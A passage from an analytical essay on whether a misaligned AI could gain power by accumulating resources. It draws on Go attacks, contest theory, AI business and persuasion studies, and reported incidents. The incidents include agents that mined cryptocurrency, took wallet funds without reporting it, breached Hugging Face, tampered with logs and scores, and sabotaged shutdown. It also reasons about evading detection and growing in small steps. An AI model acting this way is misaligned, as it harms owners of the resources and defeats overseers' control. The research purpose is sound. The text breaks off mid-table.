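Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three ways to repair the weakness. KataGo's developer had already started some of its training games from positions with rings. The updated program never lost to the original attacker, but after further training the attacker won 92% of games with a slight variation on its old method. The researchers also ran nine rounds of training that alternately improved an attacker and a defender. They then replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a design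 from image recognition, but ring attacks also beat the resulting program.

| KataGo version | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | a new trick that wins two stones as a "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
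| After nine rounds | new ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | ring attack from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |

The repairs helped somewhat, since the attackers won less often when the repaired program searched more. But the new attack on the nine-round version needed less than 5% of the defender's training compute. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the vulnerability, since a program that only plays opponents that evaluate positions as it does may never face moves that expose its errors.

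A misaligned AI's developer could be in the same position as the researchers who attacked KataGo. It can run the system as often as it wants and invent situations in which taking something looks safe but isn't. If the AI's judgement about what it can safely take has a gap like KataGo's, testers might find it at a small fraction of the cost of training the AI. Their job would be harder in one respect. Every Go game has a winner, so the researchers could see whether an attack had worked, but an AI that recognised a test could behave well and leave the gap hidden.

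An AI could look for similar blind spots in human institutions. It would not need to be better than a bank at finance to find one type of transfer that the bank's checks always miss. But the Go attackers trained against a fixed copy of the program, while a bank's staff are likely to change the checks after the first large loss.

### Where the comparison with games fails

Games give a program an unusually good chance to learn what an advantage is worth. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, 2024) describes a network trained on 500 million games, each with a definite result. At about 200 positions per game, that is roughly 100 billion positions. Slater could produce only a rough rule from 380 games.

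There is no record of successful world takeovers from which an AI could learn the right weights. It would have plenty of data on smaller matters, such as which sales messages work or which stolen passwords are still valid, so it might judge money and access quite well. It would have far less evidence of how much either adds to its chance of lasting control. The rules of a game also stay the same, so a rook remains worth about five pawns, but a government can quickly make an AI's bank balance worthless by freezing the account.

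An AI could learn from written history instead, as language models learn from text. Chess offers a partial test, because much has been written about it online. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older language model, solved 66.5% of the puzzles in Ruoss and colleagues' comparison, far more than it would have by guessing but far fewer than the specialised programs did. As of April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported that no language model was known to have reached competition level in chess by reasoning in words. Reading about a contest seems to teach a useful amount, but much less than playing it millions of times. An AI could also practise in simulations, but they would only be as good as their model of how people react.

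In chess and Go, both players also see the whole board, and each knows that the other does. Shannon contrasted chess with card games and with Kriegspiel, a version of chess in which players can't see the opponent's pieces. A misaligned AI's situation would be more like Kriegspiel, because it would have to estimate what investigators know. A position that looked favourable might already be lost because somebody had found evidence against the AI weeks before.

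Some of these differences could help the AI. It doesn't have to wait for its turn, and it could make thousands of small moves before a committee can meet. Most people it deals with have no reason to oppose it at first, and some may gain from what it does, whereas in chess one player's gain is always the other's loss.

That last advantage lasts only as long as people don't see the AI as a threat. A chess opponent resists as hard as possible from the first move, so winning a pawn doesn't make the opponent any more hostile. Taking resources in the real world can turn neutral parties into opponents, and there may be many of them, while a board game has only one opponent. An AI that gathered resources among people would need a term for how others will feel about a gain. Shannon's formula doesn't need that term, and two-player games provide no way to learn its weight.

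## Whether winning contested resources already takes strategic skill

Banks guard their money, administrators guard passwords, and several firms usually want the same customer. An AI that puts off choosing a plan still has to get past guards and rivals like these every time it gains something. Critics can object that this makes the accumulate-first argument circular. The argument is meant to show that the AI need not out-think the whole world, but premise 3 assumes that it can out-think whoever wants or guards each resource. On this view, the strategy needs as much strategic skill as a takeover planned from the start, spread over many smaller contests.

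Small contests require less long-range planning than one large one. A firm bidding for a contract has to look only a few weeks ahead, gets an answer quickly and can use what it learns in the next bid. Barak and Edelman's doubts about such planning therefore hardly apply. But people are good at short contests too, so the AI still needs some advantage over them. The objection holds unless that advantage can come from something other than strategy.

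### What it costs to compete

The economist Gordon Tullock described a simple contest that helps here, and Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, sets out its mathematics. Each contender spends effort, and its chance of winning equals its share of everybody's total effort. A firm that puts in 3 units while its rivals put in 7 wins 30% of the time. Nobody gets the effort back. If the prize is worth V, a unit of effort costs c, and the contender and its rivals put in G and R units, its average net gain is

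V × G / (G + R) − cG

Each contender raises its spending until one more unit spent adds only one unit to its expected winnings. When n equal rivals do this, each spends (n − 1)/n² of the prize. Five equal rivals therefore spend 16% each, or 80% of the prize together. Each wins a fifth of the time, so its average net gain is 4% of the prize.

Now suppose there are two rivals and one has half the other's costs. Both end up spending two-ninths of the prize, but the cheaper one gets twice as much effort for its money. It wins two-thirds of the time and nets 4/9 of the prize, while the other nets 1/9. The same formulas give the results for an AI with other costs and more rivals:

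| AI's cost per unit of effort | Against one rival: chance of winning, net gain | Against four equal rivals: chance of winning, net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Twice a rival's | 33%, 11% | stays out |
| The same | 50%, 25% | 20%, 4% |
| Half | 67%, 44% | 56%, 31% |
| A tenth | 91%, 83% | 90%, 81% |

Corchón proves that a contender does best to make no effort if its costs are too far above the others'. This is the AI's situation in the top row when it faces four rivals.

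So an AI needs an edge to gain much from contested resources, but that edge could be lower costs rather than foresight. An AI that can write a bid or an email for a tenth of what it costs a person could win most contests of this kind with ordinary judgement. That answers part of the circularity objection, though less well if rivals have cheap AI too. Two AI systems with half of everyone else's costs would drive the others out and then net 25% each, while five would be back to 4% each.

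In Corchón's version, halving a contender's costs has the same effect on its chances as doubling what the prize is worth to it. A bank stands to lose its customers' trust as well as the stolen money, so it may defend itself hard enough to cancel out an AI's lower costs.

*Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) extends the model to rivals with unequal costs who fight several battles at once, which is closer to what an accumulating AI would do. If the AI has a 2/3 chance of winning each of 20 independent contests, such as sales or job applications, it wins more than half of them about 91% of the time. But the original model assumes that losers lose only their effort. If the contests are thefts with the same odds and one failure exposes the AI, its chance of getting through ten is under 2%. To have an even chance, it would need about a 93% chance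 of succeeding at each theft.

### AI agents in business

Vending machines have become a common test of whether an AI agent can make money, since the business is simple but the agent has to run it for months. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), language models each ran one simulated machine. In its worst run, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to stock the machine and emailed executives about an urgent business failure. It then announced that the business had closed, and when the simulation carried on, it complained about unauthorised fees.

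Models have improved a great deal since then. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version of the test made by Andon Labs, the company behind the original. Each model runs the business for a simulated year, five times, and must handle dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and demands for refunds. In February 2026 Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had made just under $5,500. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly eight times Claude's average.

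In tests reported in August 2026, Andon Labs also had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 compete directly by running rival vending machines on one simulated San Francisco street. The models could email each other under pseudonyms. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, and invented competitors' quotes when it negotiated with suppliers.

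The two reports differ on which agent won. Vending Times reports that Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, while TechRepublic reports that GPT-5.6 Sol won, even though it paid customers $655 in refunds and Opus 5 paid only $8.54. The reports may cover different sets of runs. The agents used short-term tactics such as bluffing and undercutting without anyone teaching them a strategy. A simulated year also ends before a bad reputation does much harm, so the agent that broke its promises probably looks better than it would over a longer run.

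Real shops have been harder. In 2025 Anthropic let an agent called Claudius, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Claudius was good at finding suppliers but lost money. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* recounts how employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a fraction of their price. Anthropic's *Project Vend* concluded that "we would not hire Claudius". In the second phase, with newer models and better tools, the business opened vending machines in New York and London and largely stopped having loss-making weeks. Customers could still manipulate the agent, and Anthropic described the gap between a capable agent and a completely robust one as wide.

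Andon Labs also runs real machines. It had seven by August 2025, and its *Safety Report August 2025* puts their total sales at just over $14,000 before costs. People sometimes restocked the machines for a fee.

In the most recent study, *AutoVend* (October 2026), Shi, Li and colleagues gave each of five models a simulated network of 20 vending machines to run for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. They built the simulated customers from a real vending company's sales records, but had to assume how customers would react to prices. For comparison, they wrote a simple program that reorders stock by textbook rules.

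| Operator | Final assets (thousand yuan) | Stock wasted | Profit lost through poor pricing (yuan per machine per day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 0.60% | 30.18 |
| Simple rules | 211 | 0.17% | 4.32 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 0.27% | 2.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 1.85% | 4.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 0.16% | 1.32 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 0.60% | 3.29 |

All 15 runs made money, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the simple rules. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted the least stock and set the best prices for what it had on sale, but came second to last, partly because its machines stood empty on a quarter of the days. Making each small decision well was not enough to run the business well. This counts against the reply that an AI can get by on short-range skill alone, because someone still has to decide which decisions matter.

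The agents were cheap, at roughly $240 in model fees per run for GPT-6.1 Sol and $3 for DeepSeek, going by Shi and colleagues' figures. But the simple rules cost even less and beat DeepSeek, so a low cost helps an AI only against rivals who don't have something equally cheap. The simulation also had no rival sellers, so it tested management more than the ability to win contested resources.

### Paid work, persuasion and access

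An AI could also earn money by doing jobs for people. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested agents on complete freelance projects in fields such as game development, architectural design and 3D animation. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them. Models have improved considerably since, so this figure is best read as an early baseline. Many of the failures were on work that has to meet a professional standard from beginning to end, which is harder than writing a short piece of code.

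Agents have done much better at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated.

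The AI systems beat randomly recruited people by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, and the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 5.6. They also beat 56 elite debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics, had spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could win a bonus of up to £1,000.

The advantage seems to come mostly from volume. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. An AI made around 37 checkable claims per conversation, and across the human and AI groups, those that made more claims changed people's minds more. False claims worked about as well as true ones. An AI with no plan for the following week could still have this advantage, which is the kind that helps in Tullock's contest.

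In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by about 21p compared with an unrelated conversation, and canvassers from a firm that had spent years fundraising for the charity raised it by about 7p. People may be less willing to send larger sums to an unfamiliar account, so the result shows more about Claude's skill relative to the canvassers than about how much an AI could collect.

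The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had disappeared. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. An AI that gained allies through conversation would have to keep persuading them, even as other people gave them reasons to change their minds.

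Gaining access to computers is different, because an attacker needs only one attempt to work. If each attempt has a 1% chance, 100 attempts succeed at least once about 63% of the time, even if none is clever. But if each failed attempt also has a 1% chance of alerting the owner, the AI is about as likely to alert the owner first as to get in undetected. Agents can already win some of these contests. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

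### Agents that pay their own way

An AI that could pay for itself would no longer depend on a person to keep it running. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls such a system a self-sovereign agent and defines it as one that works without real-time human oversight, gets and spends enough resources to keep itself going, survives by moving or copying itself, and adapts when conditions change. ITWeb, a technology news site, turns this into four practical requirements: the agent earns money, holds it in a wallet it controls, buys its own computing power and replicates.

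| Requirement | What people have shown separately |
|---|---|
| Earning | One developer reported that an agent published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week |
| Holding funds | Truth Terminal, a chatbot, manages a cryptocurrency wallet and a social media account |
| Buying compute | Some services sell access to AI models for cryptocurrency, and new payment systems let programs pay without a person |
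| Replicating | On a platform called Spore.fun, agents create successor agents |

Qu and colleagues give two conditions for such an agent to last. Its expected income has to cover its costs, including model use, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. It also has to create new copies faster than people shut them down.

The blogging agent's $200 suggests roughly how close the first condition is to being met. Qu and colleagues cite a model that, according to its developer, costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 for a week of continuous use. If the blogging agent had cost that much, it would have had $32 left for everything else. Neither number is firm, because the comparison combines two systems and the income figure comes from a social media post.

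Even an agent that meets the second condition can die out through bad luck. Suppose copies replicate at twice the rate at which people shut them down, and each shutdown happens independently. By a standard result, the line then has a 50% chance of dying out if it starts from one copy and about a 3% chance if it starts from five. Shutdowns won't be independent, though, if every copy uses the same company's model.

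Spore.fun, launched in 2024, is the closest thing to a combined system. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes how its agents hold their own wallets, launch cryptocurrency tokens to pay their running costs and breed successors. Some lines of agents survived under market pressure and others died out. The agents run inside trusted execution environments, sealed parts of a processor that even the person who deployed the agent can't look into, so nobody else can take the keys to the agent's money.

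These systems are well short of self-sovereignty because their income is fragile and they depend on others to keep them running. Qu and colleagues point out that most agents with wallets have a single source of income, usually selling novelty tokens, so one change in a platform's rules could end it. They accept that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, adds that a wallet lets an agent act automatically but doesn't make it independent, because operators can still switch off its models or servers. Sealed hardware protects the agent's money, but somebody still has to supply electricity and a model.

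ITWeb argues that the remaining gap is procurement, since anyone can buy each of the four pieces today. Qu and colleagues are more cautious about the near term and name two unsolved problems: staying reliable over long periods and changing one's own strategy without making things worse. The AutoVend results support their caution. GLM-5.3-Flash, for instance, tried to send out more of a product than the warehouse held, corrected itself, and made the same mistake five days later. An agent that had to pay its own bills would have no sponsor to cover such errors.

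The agents that attacked Hugging Face met none of the four requirements. ITWeb notes that they earned nothing and that somebody else had paid for every machine they used. An AI can therefore be very good at gaining access while having no income. This matters for the accumulate-first argument because skill in one kind of contest may not carry over to another.

### When defenders learn

Supporters of the strategy can reply that an AI doesn't need to be good at everything. It could look for contests it usually wins and use its speed and many copies to repeat them thousands of times. The persuasion results fit this reply well, since none of the 318 estimates that Hackenburg and colleagues made for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

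The difficulty is that the other side adapts. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by giving 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and look up what the AI would have said in their place. The debaters then wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims. But they became only about one point more persuasive, which could have been chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

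Changing the rules worked much better. When the researchers made the AI write messages of about 50 words and wait about 90 seconds before sending each one, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. In terms of Tullock's contest, coaching made the humans slightly more efficient, whereas the limits took away the AI's ability to add effort easily. Institutions already use similar limits when they cap daily transfers or ask users to prove they are human. Qu and colleagues recommend similar measures, such as extra costs for fully automated accounts and monitoring for unusual purchases of computing power.

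Such limits work only where somebody controls the channel. A bank can cap transfers from its own accounts, but no one can limit how many messages an AI sends across all platforms. An AI could also divide its work among many accounts that each stay within the limit, if it can keep investigators from linking them. Also, defenders who learn may only slow an AI that learns too, as repairs to the Go program KataGo only slowed its attackers.

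Whether the AI learns as quickly is uncertain. Shi and colleagues compared an early month with a late one and found that daily growth in assets had fallen in 13 of the 15 runs, although the agents had far more information by then. Changing conditions may explain some of the decline, but the agents did not turn five months of experience into faster growth. Claudius did improve between the two phases of Project Vend, because Anthropic's staff gave it better models and tools. A misaligned AI would want the same help, but it would be hiding from the developers best placed to provide it.

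## What AI agents have taken without permission, and how it was noticed

Between December 2025 and October 2026, AI companies, outside researchers and at least one customer described cases in which AI agents took computing power, passwords, data or money without permission. These cases happened while companies and customers were training, testing or using agents for purposes other than studying power-seeking, so they bear directly on premises 3 and 4, that an AI can win resources from whoever guards them and hold them without provoking a response that stops it. The sample is biased because it leaves out every theft that nobody noticed.

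### Computing power and small payments

*Let It Flow* (2025), an Alibaba-linked technical report, describes the training of a software agent called ROME. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder, but the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs. The developers compared the times of the alerts with their training logs and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with ROME using tools and running code.

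ROME diverted some of the graphics processors meant for training to mining cryptocurrency. In one instance, it also opened a remote-access channel to a computer outside the company. It had not been prompted to do either, and its tasks didn't require them. The developers first learned of this from a firewall warning, not from the measurements they used to track ROME's progress. They went through all their logs, sorted the unsafe behaviour into three categories, and built training data and adversarial tasks to discourage it.

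A small payment is harder to spot than cryptocurrency mining. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI was training an internal model from its GPT-5.6 Sol family on a coding task. The model had to update a cryptocurrency trading prototype and deploy its contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) on Sepolia, a practice network. Deployment fees are paid in test tokens, which have no market value, and OpenAI hadn't given the model any. According to Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet*, the model first tried to get free tokens. When that failed, it searched 362 addresses with publicly known keys, found one that held enough, and paid the fees from it.

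The model's recorded reasoning shows that it considered whether this was ethical and decided that it was, because the funds looked abandoned and had no value. It then reported that it had finished the work, but didn't mention whose money it had used. OpenAI found out on 25 September, 91 days later, after expanding its monitoring that month. It has since restricted internet access further and set its monitoring to alert security staff if a model gets live access. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* reports that OpenAI believes the model relied on its own guess that nobody would be harmed instead of getting the owner's consent.

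*My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a customer's unverified post on OpenAI's community forum, describes a coding agent that spent the customer's money. The customer had told the agent to keep going until it finished and had left payment keys in a file the agent could read. When the agent reached the customer's subscription limit, it wrote a program that bought model use by the request instead. The program made 1,917 requests in one day, costing about $453, and the customer's July bill came to $812.47 despite a $600 spending limit. The coding tool's log showed none of these requests, and the customer found them on the billing page.

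### The Hugging Face breach

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is much better documented, and it grew out of tasks that agents couldn't finish. OpenAI's technical report traces it to 8 May, when OpenAI unintentionally set a training task that referred to online files the agent couldn't open. The agent kept trying, and attempted to compromise a server that supplied software packages to the training environment. Four days later, an agent that needed a different file left a note on the same server asking other agents to upload it. Others began finding such notes and writing their own, using the server as a message board.

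By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed the board and the forbidden access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs.

On 26 June, agents took administrator control of the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and decided they didn't need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the server. Staff investigated, found an account agents had created for themselves, took the server offline and cancelled the agents' passwords. Testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents were on the internet again and had set up a new message board.

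Agents in several test runs inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of its data-processing machines, copied four private code repositories, and collected passwords for its cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, which suggested that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

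OpenAI blocked the test from running, removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, and disabled 311 storage areas that they had used for messages. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the internal research model responsible for most of the intrusion.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a total of six days that three outside investigators spent at OpenAI examining the agents' motives. Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, the agents developed a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. Fortune (2026) noted that the agents spent far more of their discussion on the hardest tasks, some of which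 they had concluded were impossible. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face had told Fortune (2026) in July that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was mapping out what it could do, fairly cautiously.

On the message board, agents running on two different OpenAI models shared passwords and tools. This is evidence against Christiano's expectation that other AI systems would generally oppose or flag an AI that behaved badly. The evidence is weak because all the agents were taking the same kind of test and nobody had assigned any of them to watch the others. But it suggests that having many AI systems won't produce much oversight unless somebody gives some of them that job.

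### Requests for public data

After July, OpenAI widened its search for similar behaviour. In late September, it disclosed that it had notified dozens of organisations, including the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American financial markets. Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*, which relays BBC reporting, reports that the agents were looking for authorised public sources and that some tried to get past the sites' protections. OpenAI maintained that the government data they reached was public. Agents then published some of the SEC's data on another website, which OpenAI hadn't intended.

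24 Chasa's *OpenAI уведомява* reports that Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced, a few days before OpenAI's disclosure, that OpenAI's agents had accessed non-public files on the website of the country's public health system. Engadget identifies the site as the Medicare portal.

Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reported that the number of organisations OpenAI had notified passed 100 in October, and that the company was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of records, which it expected to take months. On 16 October, Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* that models looking up public data had broken into live systems and taken non-public records.

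SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes another case, in which outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and Nolan (2026) cites unnamed employees who had known about it for weeks. Eleven days after acknowledging it, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

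### How long detection took

| Case | What the agents took | What revealed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Processor time for mining | Cloud firewall | Alerts during training, but ROME identified only after they recurred over several runs |
| OpenAI's package server, from 12 May | A message board, then internet access | Internal team | About 14 days |
| The same server, 26 June | Administrator control | Monitoring tool, then a crash | 1 day to an alert, 9 days to find the extent |
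| Hugging Face, from 11 July | Passwords, private code and data | Hugging Face's investigation, OpenAI's monitoring tool | At most 5 days for Hugging Face, 9 days for OpenAI to make the link |
| Sepolia wallet, 26 June | Test tokens | Expanded monitoring | 91 days |

Mostly, ordinary security and accounting exposed these agents. A firewall, a crashed server or a credit card bill can reveal a problem even when nobody suspects an AI of bad motives. An AI that gathered resources for years would have to avoid many such checks, including some at companies it had never studied. But these agents seem to have made only a modest effort to hide, so a more careful one could probably stay undetected for longer.

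The detection hazard is the chance that somebody notices multiplied by the chance that they then act. If staff notice half of an agent's thefts and act on half of those, the hazard is 25%. A company that notices a problem may still mistake it for a quirk of the test. At OpenAI, staff had four occasions to act on what the agents were doing with the package server: late May, 27 June, 5 July and 19–20 July. They shut the activity down on the last two, and the first shutdown kept the agents off the internet for only about three days.

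A constant risk of being caught doesn't account for old thefts being discovered later. OpenAI found the Sepolia wallet payment three months after it happened because records of it still existed when the company improved its monitoring. Suppose an AI steals something at the start of every month for ten months, and each past theft has a 1% chance per month of turning up in a search of old records. After ten months, the thefts have been open to discovery for a combined 55 months, so the AI has about a 58% chance that nobody has found any of them. If investigators could catch each theft only in the month it happened, the chance would be about 90%. Stopping wouldn't make the AI safe, since the old thefts would remain in the records.

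These delays all come from cases that someone eventually discovered, so they probably understate how long such behaviour can go unnoticed. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that similar incidents had happened earlier without being made public. OpenAI accounts for most of the documented cases, partly because it has searched its records and published what it found. Another company may have no known incidents because its agents are safer or because it hasn't searched for them.

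### Whether any agent was saving for later

Most of these agents took what their task seemed to need. The Sepolia model used somebody else's tokens to pay a fee, and the forum customer's agent bought model use so that it could keep working. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no income and ran code in a cloud container that another organisation's customer was renting, but they were trying to get a better score on a test.

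ROME is the closest match to Omohundro's argument, because cryptocurrency is useful for many purposes and ROME's tasks didn't call for any. *Let It Flow* describes the mining as an "instrumental side effect" of reinforcement learning with tools. That may be right, but an agent that starts each training episode with no memory of the last has no obvious way to spend coins it mined earlier. ROME might also have been repeating a pattern from the code it learned from, since instructions for mining are common online.

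In at least 53 other cases, an OpenAI agent took an image from a ChatGPT user's activity and moved it elsewhere, although its task didn't require this. The users had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, but the company admitted that their permission didn't cover what the agents did. Taking something unnecessary isn't the same as accumulating it, and it's hard to see how the agents could have used the images later.

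In the Hugging Face case, agents came closer to stockpiling. On 10 July, an agent found 14 users' passwords, checked that they worked, and posted them on the message board, where agents in later tests could use them. From 9 to 13 July, agents used an account on another company's platform to store passwords and software for the attack. On 19 July, an internal model that had not taken part in the earlier activity found key material that other agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of the package server.

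The resources outlasted the agents that gathered them and helped a model that had gathered none of them. This can happen without any agent intending it. Replacing a model may therefore not end its accumulation, because a successor can inherit what is left on a server. OpenAI reported that the agents that built the second message board had trained during the weeks when the first one existed. Wiping the server may not have removed everything, because the model could have learned in training that such a board was useful.

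Supporters of the accumulate-first argument can also say that these agents didn't stockpile resources only because their tasks were short. If the Sepolia model's job had been to deploy a contract every week for a year, the reasoning that justified using the wallet once would also have favoured keeping its key. On this view, long-running agents would stockpile for the same reason that today's agents take what they need immediately. This extrapolation is plausible, but none of these cases tests it. A long-running agent would also have more reason to ask for a proper budget, since it would have time to wait for an answer.

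### What controlled tests can add

Incidents can't show whether an agent took resources to save them or to finish its task, because nobody runs the same agent again with the need removed. Experiments can include that second run. They could also use a measure of how many options an agent keeps open, and *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) develops one. Empowerment is the mutual information between an agent's actions and what happens next, roughly how much one can learn about the result from knowing what the agent did. An agent that picks at random among eight doors to eight different rooms has an empowerment of 3 bits, or zero if all the doors lead to the same room.

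The paper treats an agent as a policy in a Markov decision process, the model behind Turner and colleagues' theorems, and averages this quantity over the states the agent visits. The result, "effective empowerment", is meant as a stand-in for general ability. Higher empowerment means more influence on what happens next and, if every reward is equally likely, a higher expected reward. Effective empowerment is close to POWER, but it depends on how the agent behaves as well as on what it could do. An agent that always took the same door would score zero at that point, because an observer who knew where it stood would already know its action.

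A high score therefore doesn't show that an agent wants power. A competent agent that stays within its permissions can have more influence on its surroundings than an incompetent one that takes things without permission. To study accumulation, an experimenter would need to give an agent two equally good ways of finishing a task, one of which leaves it with more options afterwards, and count how often it chooses that one.

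Experiments on shutdown are closer to a test of instrumental goals. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs, despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. Survival is the first of Bostrom's convergent goals. But staying on also lets a model finish its task, so the result is consistent with a model that was only trying to complete its work.

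Critics of such experiments object that the prompt may produce the behaviour. Language models have learned from a great deal of fiction in which machines refuse to be switched off, so a model told that it will soon be shut down may continue that story. The same objection applies to simulated societies in which agents compete for scarce food or energy, since the agents can see from the rules that they are in a struggle for survival. Explicitly instructing a model to allow shutdown rules out some misunderstandings, but the model may still be role-playing.

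The incidents are less open to this objection. Nobody told ROME a story about a machine that needed money, and the Sepolia model was working on an ordinary coding job. But unlike experiments, incidents have no control group. Experimental results can also be skewed, because Needham and colleagues (2025) showed that leading models can often tell when they are being evaluated. A model that recognises a test may act out a dramatic role, or it may behave better than it would elsewhere.

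A more convincing experiment would leave out any mention of survival or scarcity. The agent would get a routine job that it could finish with what it had, with a spare password or an idle server within reach. In half the runs, the agent would expect more work later, and in the other half, the run would end with the job. Taking the spare resource mainly when it expected more work would be evidence that the agent was saving, whereas if it did so equally often in both cases, it would probably be taking things indiscriminately.

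Such a test would need many runs. If an agent took nothing in 300 runs, the experimenter could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%, but a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 10,000 cases across a million sessions.

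## Growing in steps too small to provoke a response

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's staff saw an alert and let the test run continue. Governments face the same choice between acting and waiting whenever a rival grows stronger. Acting at once has drawbacks, but waiting may leave them with something harder to stop. Political scientists call acting early preventive action, and their theory of when states do it bears directly on premise 4, that an AI can hold its gains without provoking a response that stops it.

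### Why a declining state may attack first

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should always be some peaceful division that both would prefer. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight anyway. One of his answers is that a state that is growing stronger can't commit to today's division. It will be able to demand more later, and no higher authority can hold it to its promise. A rival may therefore attack while its chances of winning are still good, even if both sides dislike war and understand each other perfectly.

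The declining state may fight a preventive war because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great leverage over a country that relied on oil. Fearon also quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

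Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a simple condition. The rising state's chance of winning a war is about to increase by Δ, and fighting destroys a fraction d of whatever is in dispute. If both states are patient, the defender prefers to fight now when

Δ(1 − d) > d

Roughly, it fights when the shift in power is larger than the cost of fighting. If the stake is worth 100 points and fighting destroys 10, it fights when the shift is more than about 11 points.

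Suppose the rising state's chance of winning a war will jump from 30% to 60%. If the defender fights now, it has a 70% chance of winning the 90 points that remain after a war, so it expects 63. If it waits, the rising state can expect 54 points from a war and will accept nothing less, which leaves the defender 46. The defender should therefore fight now. The table also shows what happens if the same 30-percentage-point rise comes in four steps of 7.5.

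| Rising state's chance of winning | Defender's points if it fights before the step | Defender's points if it accepts the step |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 60% | 63 | 46 |
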